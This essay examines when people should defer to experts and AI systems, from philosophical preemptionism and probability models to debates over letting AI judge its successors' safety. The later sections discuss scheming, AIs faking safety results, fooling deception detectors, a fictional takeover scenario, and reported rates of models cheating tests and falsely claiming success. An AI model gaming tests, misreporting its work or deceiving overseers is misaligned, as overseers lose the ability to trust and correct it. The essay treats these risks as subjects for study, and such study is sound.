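Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski cannot hold both that an expert's conclusion replaces a layperson's own reasons and that the layperson can use those reasons to dismiss the expert. He says a patient should look for evidence from outside the expert's field, such as what other doctors say. He also warns against rejecting claims merely because they sound absurd. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator and somebody makes it 12 metres longer. The gap under it would be 1.9 metres all the way round, though most people expect it to be close to zero. A layperson who overruled mathematicians whenever he felt certain would get this wrong.

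In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey adds the case of an expert who uses his authority to do harm. One of her examples, as Hexsel recounts it, is an American gynaecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor says that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption appears to require the patient to set aside her own reasons for thinking otherwise. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this doctor does not believe what he says. A patient who sees him behave improperly has reason to doubt his sincerity, so his statement doesn't replace her reasons. This answers the objection, but preemption now depends on the patient judging for herself whether the doctor is honest, which she may be unable to do if he lies before he does anything suspicious.

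### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a user should let the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons on the question. He sees its appeal, since some systems are more accurate than any human expert in a narrow field, don't get tired, and improve faster than people do. But he rejects it because he thinks the standard objections to preemptionism are stronger when the authority is an AI.

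One of those objections is that an authority can overlook something the layperson knows. Lange expects users to miss such oversights more often with AI, because a system's impressive results lead them to assume it has already considered their reasons. This is a real danger, but it comes from users misjudging the system. A user who respected Grundmann's limits would ask what information the system had been given.

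Lange also thinks AI makes it harder to escape a corrupt source. Algorithms choose much of what people read, often without their noticing, and he says AI outputs lack the hesitation and visible reasoning that can reveal a bad human expert. That lack is more typical of image classifiers than of chatbots, which often hedge and will give reasons when asked. But these hedges and reasons may not match how the chatbot reached its answer.

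His third worry is that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a system's unexplained output will depend on the system without understanding the case.

Lange proposes instead that the AI's output should contribute to the user's reasons. His rule tells her to defer to a recognised artificial authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
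- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a human expert or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

He thinks this keeps users alert and so helps protect their skills. He also admits that few current AI systems qualify as authorities. The closest to qualifying are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. The rule would rarely apply to the patient with the swollen toe, because his chatbot would first have to qualify as an authority.

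### Whether a user can apply the rule

One strength of the four conditions is that none requires the user to check the conclusion itself. However, it is easier in some cases than in others for her to tell whether a condition holds. A hospital can read on the label that its system is for adult chest X-rays and avoid using it on children. A general chatbot has no such label. Even if its developer had tested it on gout, the patient couldn't easily tell whether the tests covered people who also have kidney disease.

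Signs of unreliability are even harder for one person to see. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the user can't recognise its errors, a year of its answers will look the same to her as a year of correct ones, so she has to rely on other people's tests of the system.

A patient can easily notice when authorities disagree, by phoning a second doctor for example, but will find it harder to know whether the second source is comparably reliable. If the AI is right 95% of the time and an independent doctor 90%, the AI is right in about 68% of their yes-or-no disagreements, so a patient who withholds judgment may miss a diagnosis that is probably correct. A lack of disagreement from a second AI is weak reassurance, because it may have made the same mistake.

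With novel evidence, a chatbot user has an advantage over a doctor's patient because she can scroll up and see exactly what she typed. If she left out a new medication, she can add it and ask again, as Lange recommends. But she can't see whether the system gave the medication proper weight, and people easily convince themselves that their case is special. In the example above, the user gained 20 correct answers from 40 well-chosen overrides. If she also overrides the AI in a random set of other disagreements because she wrongly thinks she has information it lacks, about 21 of those overrides will cancel the gain.

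In practice, Lange's rule is very close to preemption with defeaters. Grundmann also lets the layperson use her own evidence if the expert missed it, and he limits the expert's authority to their field. Someone who learns that a source is biased has a reason to stop treating it as an authority. Two equally good authorities who contradict each other can't both replace a layperson's reasons, so a preemptionist would have to suspend judgement as well. When none of the conditions holds, Lange's user defers, as a preemptionist would.

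The remaining difference is mostly about confidence. If the AI's output is one reason among several, a user who disagrees with it should be less sure of it, even when she has no new evidence and ends up accepting the answer. Lange's definition implies this, but his rule has no step for lowering confidence. A user who followed the rule exactly would be equally confident in the 89% cases and the 97.8% cases, and would go ahead with the operation in both.

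### Deferring to a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom applies the same idea to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in practically every field. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he argues that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. Bostrom uses this principle in discussing which values to give a superintelligence. He suggests that people might specify a way of finding the right values and leave the superintelligence to do most of the reasoning.

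Zagzebski's justification of authority requires comparing the AI's beliefs with ours, and the track-record argument gets stronger as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI in the example were right 99.9% of the time, it would be right in about 99.8% of its disagreements with the user. She would almost never be right to override it unless she had information it lacked, and a superintelligence would presumably lack very little.

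But Bostrom's premise is about what a superintelligence believes, and people would have only what it tells them. The gynaecologist knew standard practice better than any of his patients did. Even a long record of correct answers would not prove that a superintelligence was honest, because a deceptive one could tell the truth whenever it expected people to check.

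## Mathematical models of deference

A patient who has decided to defer to a doctor still has to decide how confident to be. If the doctor thinks gout is 90% likely, the simplest answer is that the patient should think so too. Philosophers who study belief in terms of probability write this as

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

where H is the claim, P is the person's own probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the principle with his local weather forecaster. Given that her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too. A set of probabilities that someone follows in this way is an expert function, and it need not belong to a person. The philosopher Gallow gives the example of David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which someone who knows the objective chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident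 that it will happen.

The principle resembles a numerical version of preemption, because the person's earlier opinion does not appear in the result. But P already reflects all her own evidence, and the principle holds only if that evidence adds nothing to the expert's. It failed in the example where the AI was right 95% of the time and the user 70% of the time, because the AI had not taken into account what the user knew.

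### More information or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Hall distinguishes database experts, who deserve deference because they have more information, from analyst experts, who deserve it because they are better at judging what one piece of information implies about another. A nurse who has seen a laboratory report that the patient has not is a database expert for the patient, while a specialist who reads the same report with the patient is an analyst expert.

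An AI system can have information that its user lacks, or it can be better at evaluating information they share. A chatbot that finds a recall notice for a patient's drug has information the patient lacked, and he can read the notice himself. An image classifier that receives the same X-ray as the radiologist has no extra information, so any advantage must lie in how it evaluates the image, and she has nothing comparable to look up. The conclusions that people cannot check seem to come mostly from systems of the second kind.

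Elga makes a similar division. He defers to the forecaster's information and also to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If she is drunk, her information may be excellent but her judgement is not. The opposite case is one where her judgement is fine but she doesn't know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. Her probability for rain is 5%, and his should be higher. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom someone follows in this way a guru, and an adviser whose actual probability one adopts an expert. If P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X for the person's extra information, the rule for a guru is

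P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

If the forecaster thinks that seeded clouds like today's produce rain 40% of the time, Elga's probability of rain should be 40%. If the forecaster already knew about the seeding, her probability given X would equal her current probability, and the two rules would give the same answer. Someone who follows the guru rule therefore never counts the same evidence twice, which Grundmann worried would happen when people add their own reasons to an expert's.

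It can be hard to work out what an adviser would think if they knew a fact that only you have. An amateur detective with a new clue, for example, may not know how it fits with the rest of the police file, so he can't tell what the chief inspector would conclude from it. When the adviser is a chatbot, the user can avoid this problem by following Lange's advice to add the missing fact and ask again.

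### Doubts about the adviser

Elga thinks that people should rarely treat anyone as an expert or a guru. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain that they can recognise good advisers.

A weighted average is a simple way to include that doubt. Let q be the patient's probability that the doctor really is better placed than he is, x her probability for gout, and s his own. His new probability is then

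q × x + (1 − q) × s

If the patient had thought 30%, the authority says 90%, and he is 80% sure of her (q = 0.8), his confidence becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. In this model, his own reasons stop affecting how confident he should be only when q is 1, so preemption is the special case of complete certainty about the authority.

The weight q can't stay fixed, however. A patient who remained 99% sure of his doctor while she told him to take 4,000 pills an hour would end up almost certain that he should take them. Her advice is evidence about whether she deserves deference, so q has to be the probability that she does, given what she has just said. It is harder to say how far q should fall when an AI system contradicts expert consensus, because the surprising answer might be right.

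### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The basic principle also fails when the expert doubts itself. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Their simplest example can be adapted to a hospital that owns two diagnostic systems, A and B. The hospital knows that exactly one of them is reliable and calls that one the expert, whichever it is. A gives a 70% probability that A is the reliable one, and B gives a 60% probability that B is.

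Suppose the hospital learns that the expert's opinions are A's. A is 70% confident that it is reliable, so under the basic principle the hospital should be 70% confident of this too. But the hospital has just learned that A is reliable, so it should be certain. The same conflict affects ordinary questions. If A would put the probability of gout at 90% assuming it is reliable and at 50% otherwise, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Under the principle the hospital should adopt that figure, but because it knows that A is reliable, it should say 90%. The basic principle thus works only for experts who are certain of their own reliability, and it would be bad to demand that certainty of an AI system.

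Several philosophers, including Hall and Elga, have defended a repair, which is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. This gives the right answers of 100% and 90%. Dorst and colleagues accept it as a requirement of deference but show that it is far too weak. Suppose instead that each system is 80% confident that the *other* one is reliable. Whichever system is reliable will then bet on the other, so a hospital that lets the reliable system choose is certain to lose and would do better to toss a coin. The repaired principle still permits the hospital to defer, because either system would become certain of the truth if it learned that it was the expert.

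Dorst and colleagues propose a stronger condition, total trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

the person's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

Under this condition, a person who learns that an engineer's estimate of a bridge's maximum load is at least 40 tonnes should also estimate at least 40 tonnes. The condition covers probabilities too, since the probability of a claim is an estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It allows her to be more confident than the expert, as the case of the modest system required. It also excludes the two systems that bet on each other. If the hospital learns that the expert is at least 80% confident that A is the expert, it can infer that the expert is B. Its own confidence that A is the expert should then be zero, but the condition requires at least 80%.

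### Letting the expert decide

The main result of Dorst and colleagues' paper is that someone totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle it as by using her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

Half of the proof is simple. Suppose total trust fails because a person expects a gamble to pay only $80 when the expert values it at $100 or more. She can choose between the gamble and a certain $99, or let the expert choose for her. If the expert's estimate never falls between $99 and $100, the expert will take the gamble only when it values the gamble at $100 or more. She expects to lose $19 each time compared with taking the $99, so she would rather always take the $99 than let the expert choose.

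Trusting an expert about each claim separately isn't enough to justify letting the expert make decisions. In another of the paper's examples, a person thinks three possible outcomes are 17%, 56% and 27% likely. If she learns that the expert's confidence in a claim is at least a certain level, she is willing to be at least that confident too, even when the claim is conditional on another. But a bet that pays 29 on the first outcome, loses 3 on the second and loses 13 on the third looks good to the expert whatever its exact opinions are, while by her own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. A manager could therefore agree with an AI system's answer to every yes-or-no question she thinks to ask and still have reason not to let it run the budget.

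The paper also proves that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the expert to do better on a single measure does not guarantee total trust. One such measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who expects the expert to get a better Brier score than she would on every claim. Yet when the expert is 90% confident of one claim, she thinks the right figure is 80%. If an operation is worthwhile only above 85%, the expert's figure favors operating and hers does not. A developer who reports that a model beats doctors on a single accuracy score has therefore not shown that hospitals should let it decide.

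Most real deference is local. People trust a weather forecaster about the weather, for example, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. On a single question, someone can totally trust an expert without adopting its probabilities, even if the expert has no doubts about itself. In the paper's example, a system gives a claim probabilities of 100%, 60%, 60% and 0% in four equally likely cases. The claim is true in the 100% case, false in the 0% case, and true in one of the two 60% cases, so it is true only half the time when the system gives it 60%. Acting on the claim gains 5 if it is true and loses 7 if it is false, so acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 58%. A user who knows only that the claim is true half the time will not act, and gets 0. If she lets the system decide, it will act in three of the four cases, for a total of 5 + 5 − 7 = 3.

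If she knows how overconfident the system is, she can do better still by acting only when it reports 100% confidence, which gets her 5. Total trust compares handing over the decision with ignoring the expert, so it doesn't imply that handing over is better than listening and then adjusting. But she can adjust only if somebody has checked how often the claims the system gives 60% confidence turn out to be true.

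### What an error-free record supports

Elga separates how far to defer to an adviser from what to do with her opinion once that is settled. He offers no general answer to the first question, which he thinks is as broad as asking when evidence supports a hypothesis. For an AI system, the natural place to start is its track record.

Suppose people check 300 of a system's answers and find no mistakes. If its true error rate is e and its errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − e)^300. At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So either the error rate is below about 1%, or the result had less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore say that the error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. After n answers without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

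The calculation assumes that the checkers chose the answers at random from the relevant kind and would have noticed any mistake. If they miss half of all mistakes, the bound doubles to about 2%. If the 300 questions are really 30 questions, each worded ten slightly different ways, and the system gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the bound is about 10%. Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because a developer who tests twenty systems, each with a 1% error rate, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one perfect run to publish.

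### Answers outside the record

The bound applies only to answers of the kind that people checked. For any other kind, the user needs one more number. Let t be the probability that the record carries over, meaning that the system is as accurate on the new questions as on the old ones. If it is right with probability a when the record carries over and b when it does not, the overall probability that an answer is right is

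p = t × a + (1 − t) × b

If t = 0.8, a = 0.99 (from the 300 answers) and b = 0.5 (guessing on a yes-or-no question), then p = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89. Most of the remaining doubt comes from t. Checking ten times as many answers, again without finding an error, would raise a to 0.999 but p only to 0.899, and even an infinite perfect record could not raise p above 0.9. Raising t to 0.9, with the original 300 answers, would bring p to 0.94.

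The chosen value of b can be too high. An open-ended question has many wrong answers, so a guess is almost never right. A system that deliberately misleads people on questions they can't check could also do worse than chance. With b = 0, p falls to 0.79.

### When to act

The inequality from the gout drug gives the threshold for acting on any conclusion. With G for the gain if the conclusion is right and L for the loss if it is wrong, both compared with not acting, it becomes

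p > L / (G + L)

Equivalently, acting has a positive expected value when L/G is below a limit of p/(1 − p). At p = 0.892, this limit is 0.892/0.108, so the loss must be less than about eight times the gain. The limit depends heavily on t, as the table shows for a = 0.99 and b = 0.5.

| Probability that the record carries over (t) | Probability that the answer is right (p) | Acting pays while L is less than |
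| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 3 × G |
| 0.8 | 0.892 | 8 × G |
| 0.9 | 0.941 | 16 × G |
| 0.95 | 0.966 | 28 × G |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 × G |

People who can't estimate t can still work out how high it must be to justify accepting the conclusion. If a wrong conclusion would do twenty times as much harm as a right one would do good, p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.952, so t must exceed about 0.92. They may find it easier to say whether they are that confident than to name a figure.

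The threshold applies to a single decision and can mislead an organisation that makes many. Suppose a company acts on 1,000 conclusions of the same uncheckable kind. With the figures above, there is an 80% chance that the record carries over and the company makes about 10 mistakes, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and the company makes about 500. The average is 108, but the actual number will almost certainly not be close to that. If the company could absorb 108 mistakes but not 500, the average is the wrong number to plan with. The company also can't act on a few conclusions first to see how they turn out, unless mistakes become apparent in some other way.

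### What bears on the carry-over probability

A track record on checkable questions cannot establish the probability that an AI system stays accurate on uncheckable ones. A system that stays accurate on uncheckable questions and one that starts guessing there could both have given the same 300 correct answers to checkable questions. If the record is equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes's theorem it should not change anyone's view of which system they have, and neither should another 3,000 correct answers of the same kind.

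When people lack only the time to check every answer, they can check a random sample. The sampled answers are of the same kind as the rest, so t is close to 1 as long as the checkers can recognise mistakes.

People can judge a system's answers to questions nobody can check now by its accuracy on earlier questions that later became checkable. For example, it may have predicted a protein's shape before anyone measured it, or answered a mathematical question two years before it was settled. Suppose that 20 new kinds of question became checkable, and that on 18 of them the system proved as accurate as its earlier record suggested. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rough estimate, gives a probability of (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.86, that the same will be true of the next kind. This estimate applies to questions that will never become checkable only if they resemble those that did. They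 may be harder, perhaps because people settled the easier ones first.

Knowing how a system works would also help people judge whether a method that is sound for one kind of question is sound for another. An engineer can explain why a calculation that works for a 50-metre bridge will work for a 60-metre one but fail for a suspension bridge. As Duede argued, nobody can yet give this kind of explanation for what a large neural network has learned.

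The value of t should also depend on how developers trained the system. If they rewarded correct answers where they could check and convincing ones where they could not, the system learned to answer the two kinds of question differently, and t should be lower. It should be lower still if the system can identify which answers people will check.

A user who marks an AI system wrong whenever it contradicts her learns nothing about its accuracy that she didn't assume at the start. Elga gives the reason in a related case, in which two friends who are equally good judges watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, the disagreement alone would give her evidence that she is the better judge, which Elga thinks is absurd.

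Asking the system whether its record carries over has a similar flaw, because nobody can check the reply either. Asking a different AI system is better if the two do not make the same errors, but the user then needs a value of t for the second system's judgements about the first.

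## The argument over letting AI judge its successors' safety

A developer that asks one AI system whether another is safe must decide how much to trust the answer. At present people make the final judgement, with growing help from AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic has built agents that audit its new models. But people may not be able to keep up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that the work of making advanced AI safe may have to happen fast, and that human researchers are slow and few. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), Lermen expects automation to speed up AI capabilities more than alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

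Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, describes what this might be like in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). AI agents finish 10,000 research tasks a day that would each take a person four hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. A human researcher still presses the "approve" button, but she can't read what she approves and would not know if the agents were faking their safety results.

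Some of that work would concern successor systems, which are AI systems that earlier ones help to build, train or evaluate. A developer might then believe that its seventh system is safe because the sixth judged it safe, and trust the sixth because the fifth approved it. Under full deference, people leave virtually all safety research, safety judgements and strategy to AI systems whose work they cannot check.

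### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. He says people hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to seriously harm them if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when they let AI systems choose what to do, even if a person still has to agree. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of his code has handed over trust, because the model could have planted security holes that he wouldn't notice. He also hands over decisions if he accepts all the model's designs except the obviously insane ones.

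An AI can become able to take over long before humans stop giving it orders. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo's group wrote, a company lets a system called Agent-4 design its own successor. From then on Agent-4 could take over, but executives and politicians go on giving orders for months, and the AI obeys them. Kokotajlo compares this later stage to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

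One commenter objected that a company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had handed over trust. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. Another commenter described a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. That case seems closest to approving a successor, because a board that votes on an AI-written safety report it cannot check has kept the decision only in form.

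Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to trust AI systems too early and to hand decisions over to them too late. He says that, to a first approximation, people should trust only systems that deserve it. Ryan Greenblatt replied that handing over trust could be right even if there is a serious chance that the systems are plotting against people, as long as the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo had already allowed for that. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AI systems might later hand decisions back.

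### Deferring to systems that are barely good enough

Greenblatt develops his own view in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He would much prefer more time for safety work, but he asks what a developer should do if it has only months and cannot slow down.

He assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goal while behaving well under observation. He also sets aside tampering with the training data, and systems that behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. He says avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. The remaining question is whether a system that isn't scheming would be good enough at the job.

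Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over safety research and strategy. He thinks more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise. The less capable systems would still be fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. A smarter system might work 500 times as fast instead of 20, but people would need at least a few months to prepare the handover either way, so the extra speed would save little time.

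This plan needs an AI that is capable enough to judge its successor but still manageable, which may not be possible. Judging safety might require an AI to match the best human experts at learning from a few examples. An AI that could do this might soon far surpass people by training on more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require this ability, but he isn't confident.

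Greenblatt hopes the first systems will fall within what he calls a Basin of Good Deference, in which case they would not need to be perfect. Systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so without causing a catastrophe. If they were good at everything except strategy, people could handle strategy until a later system was ready. Greenblatt is "pretty confident that something like this is real" but admits that the basin may be very hard to reach. If the systems get a good start, he puts the chance that they manage the risks with a small or moderate lead over rivals, perhaps a month, at ">90%?" (the question mark is his). The estimate does not include the chance of getting a good start.

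### Testing for a good start

Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test. Developers could remove a field such as string theory from a system's training data, then check how much of it the system rediscovers against the known results. They could give it pieces of the real job and judge its work on the smaller ones. They could also ask it to reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual work held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which it would not have seen in training.

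His most informative proposal is for developers to deliberately train some systems with poorer oversight, or only on short tasks, then measure how they behave on harder tasks that people can still check. This experiment comes close to measuring t, the carry-over probability from the calculations on track records. If behaviour gets much worse as oversight weakens, nobody should expect good work where there is no oversight at all. t should rise if behaviour holds up across everything people can check, though they still can't check the most important tasks.

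The tests could cover years of work. A system working at 50 times human speed would do about 20 years of work in five months, and a trial a fifth as long would take one month and cover about four years. But a developer in a hurry might not have time to check the results. Greenblatt admits that in some important fields, people may need years, or at least many months, to check a multi-year project, because checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

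Safety researchers also disagree so much that it may seem impossible to say what good judgement is. Greenblatt answers that several researchers who disagree sharply, including Rohin Shah and Nate Soares, all have good enough judgement for the purpose, and that worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower. That is plausible if each of them would notice when his approach was failing, but a failure that nobody noticed would do harm beyond slowing the work.

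### Safer than people, or safe?

Clymer instead asks only whether handing the task to AI is safer than keeping people in charge, since people also leak secrets, make mistakes and approve things they haven't read. He says the AI systems must be more capable than the people they replace at everything relevant to the task. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning that they will keep behaving as they did in tests.

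He expects capability to be fairly easy to show, through interviews, trial work and attempts to rediscover research held out of the training data. On trustworthiness, he argues that a system that behaves well in realistic tests would be unlikely to change suddenly when the real task began, unless it had been faking. For a task much longer than any test, he argues by induction that systems that start out safe will keep checking themselves and each other at least as well as people would have, and so will still be safe at each later stage. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small nudge. He says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds, but thinks AI agents could investigate it as well as people could.

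One of his conditions is that the systems must not all go wrong together. If they were copies of one model, a persuasive philosophical argument might change every copy's values, leaving none to object.

Clymer also considers asking a system whether people should defer to it. This is epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source to establish its own reliability. A trustworthy system, an overconfident one and a deceptive one might all say yes. A no would be more informative, since a system seeking power would have little reason to give that answer.

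A commenter objected that a system can fail at a new task without ever having faked anything, just as a kind and honest musician who takes charge of the economy may ruin it. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that the system is skilled enough. The commenter answered that moral reasoning about new problems is also a skill, and that it may be missing from the developer's list of skills.

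### Judging work one could not have produced

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI that gives them good ones. He imagined that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy had wanted an AI to tell it whether its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 rested on social conformity, and that whenever it held an essay contest for criticism, the judges gave the prize to somebody reassuring. An AI trained on those judges' ratings would learn to reassure them.

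Clymer replied that developers should train the AI to imitate how good researchers improve their views, rather than the views themselves. Developers might start with an AI that imitates one researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build and check an AI that imitates the same researcher working for six months, and so on up to decades. Each step would be small, so each new AI would be unlikely to behave very differently from the last unless it was faking.

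John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that ten people with three months each often can't do what one person does in six months, because some thinking has to happen in order and each handover loses context. He added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it "did not work at all". Clymer conceded that the scheme was only an illustration and said he expects developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them for the rest. Wentworth asked why success on the checkable tasks should carry over. Clymer proposed watching how the system responds to new evidence. If it changes its mind as sensibly as the most sensible people do, and isn't faking, it should reach about the same conclusions they would after long reasoning.

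This is a better test than asking whether people like the system's conclusions, but doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. The judges in his example would presumably also have thought it sensible to move towards the reassuring view.

Clymer considers faking the main problem people have to solve, and he thinks experiments can show which kinds of training produce it. Another commenter doubted this, because a developer who trains a system against a deception detector can't easily tell whether the deception is gone or the system has learned to hide it. Clymer suggested checking with a second detector that is kept out of the training. That helps unless a system that learns to fool the first detector can also fool the second.

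Wentworth and Greenblatt had a similar exchange about what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine on a quick reading but isn't. Wentworth argued that a safe handover requires recognising slop and building a system whose more powerful descendants stay aligned. In his view, this is already the core of the original problem, so handing over doesn't avoid it. Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of handing over to aliens or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that slop from aliens would be fatal, but that with humans it would depend on the details. The safety of a handover therefore depends largely on whether trained AI systems are more like careful colleagues or more like aliens. Greenblatt is aiming for a system that does as well as a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers".

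### Experiments and the arguments behind them

Carlsmith thinks people can judge a good deal of AI-produced alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separates empirical research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. He is fairly hopeful about empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating science. AI systems could then do a huge amount of it, including work that helps people automate conceptual research. Some early evidence comes from the easy end of empirical research, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI researchers reduced ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure.

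Carlsmith is also reassured that other fields have the same trouble evaluating work, because this gives companies a reason to solve it. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late for alignment.

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, challenges the idea that experiments alone could justify an AI-written safety method. Suppose an AI invents a way of training safe systems, and people check it only by its test results. They need a reason to think the tests would have caught an unsafe system. To give that reason, they must write the same kind of safety argument that a human-designed method would need, so the automated plan "collapses" into a human-written one. People can avoid this by reading the AI's own arguments for its method and its experiments, but then they have to judge those arguments.

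A finding that a model is unsafe can also mislead. An AI testing another model might try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes the model misbehave. The misbehaviour would look like a sign of bad intentions, but it might almost never happen in real use. People would have to understand how the AI found it to know how seriously to take it.

Irving and his co-authors accept that the collapse may be harmless, because automation could still save a lot of labour. They also leave aside the case where people trust AI systems to know when they are right, so their argument doesn't refute Greenblatt. But his tests need the same kind of justification, since somebody has to explain why a system that can rediscover string theory would also judge its successor well.

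### Errors without any plot

Irving returned to the subject with colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

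Researchers can't safely test a powerful system in situations where it could do great harm, so they have to test something else and judge how much the result means. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Training that rewards human approval then removes only the errors people notice. AI agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

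They also describe how individually sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If the papers provide no evidence when the theory is wrong, the probability of scheming is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

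Human scientists make mistakes of this kind too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, whereas one overconfident safety assessment might lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

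The paper's evidence about current models is less worrying than its forecast. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the paper says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It reasonably predicts that they will become harder to catch as tasks get harder.

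Greenblatt also worries that training will produce systems that merely satisfy human judges, so he wants to weaken the oversight and see what happens. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, on finished research that a system hasn't seen and on tasks that experts can check but other people can't. They also discuss having AI systems debate each other to help human judges. The two sides would run many of the same tests and differ mainly over whether a developer could rely on the results.

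Results in decision theory also suggest caution about deferring to AI. Dorst and colleagues showed that letting an AI settle every decision requires total trust in its beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds that any difference between the AI's values and those of the person delegating must be very small. A developer could require less before delegating a single narrow judgement.

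### Fifty approvals in a row

Suppose each system judges its successor correctly 99% of the time, and a wrong approval spoils every later generation. If the judgements are independent, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60%. For a 95% chance, each judgement would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Now let r be the chance, at each step, that somebody finds and fixes the fault in an unsound line of systems, making it sound again.

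| Chance of repair at each step (r) | Sound after 50 steps | Sound after 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 50.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

If an unsound AI has a chance r of being repaired in each generation, the chance of soundness stops falling and settles at r/(r + 0.01). Clymer's "bowl" and Greenblatt's "basin" both depend on r being well above zero.

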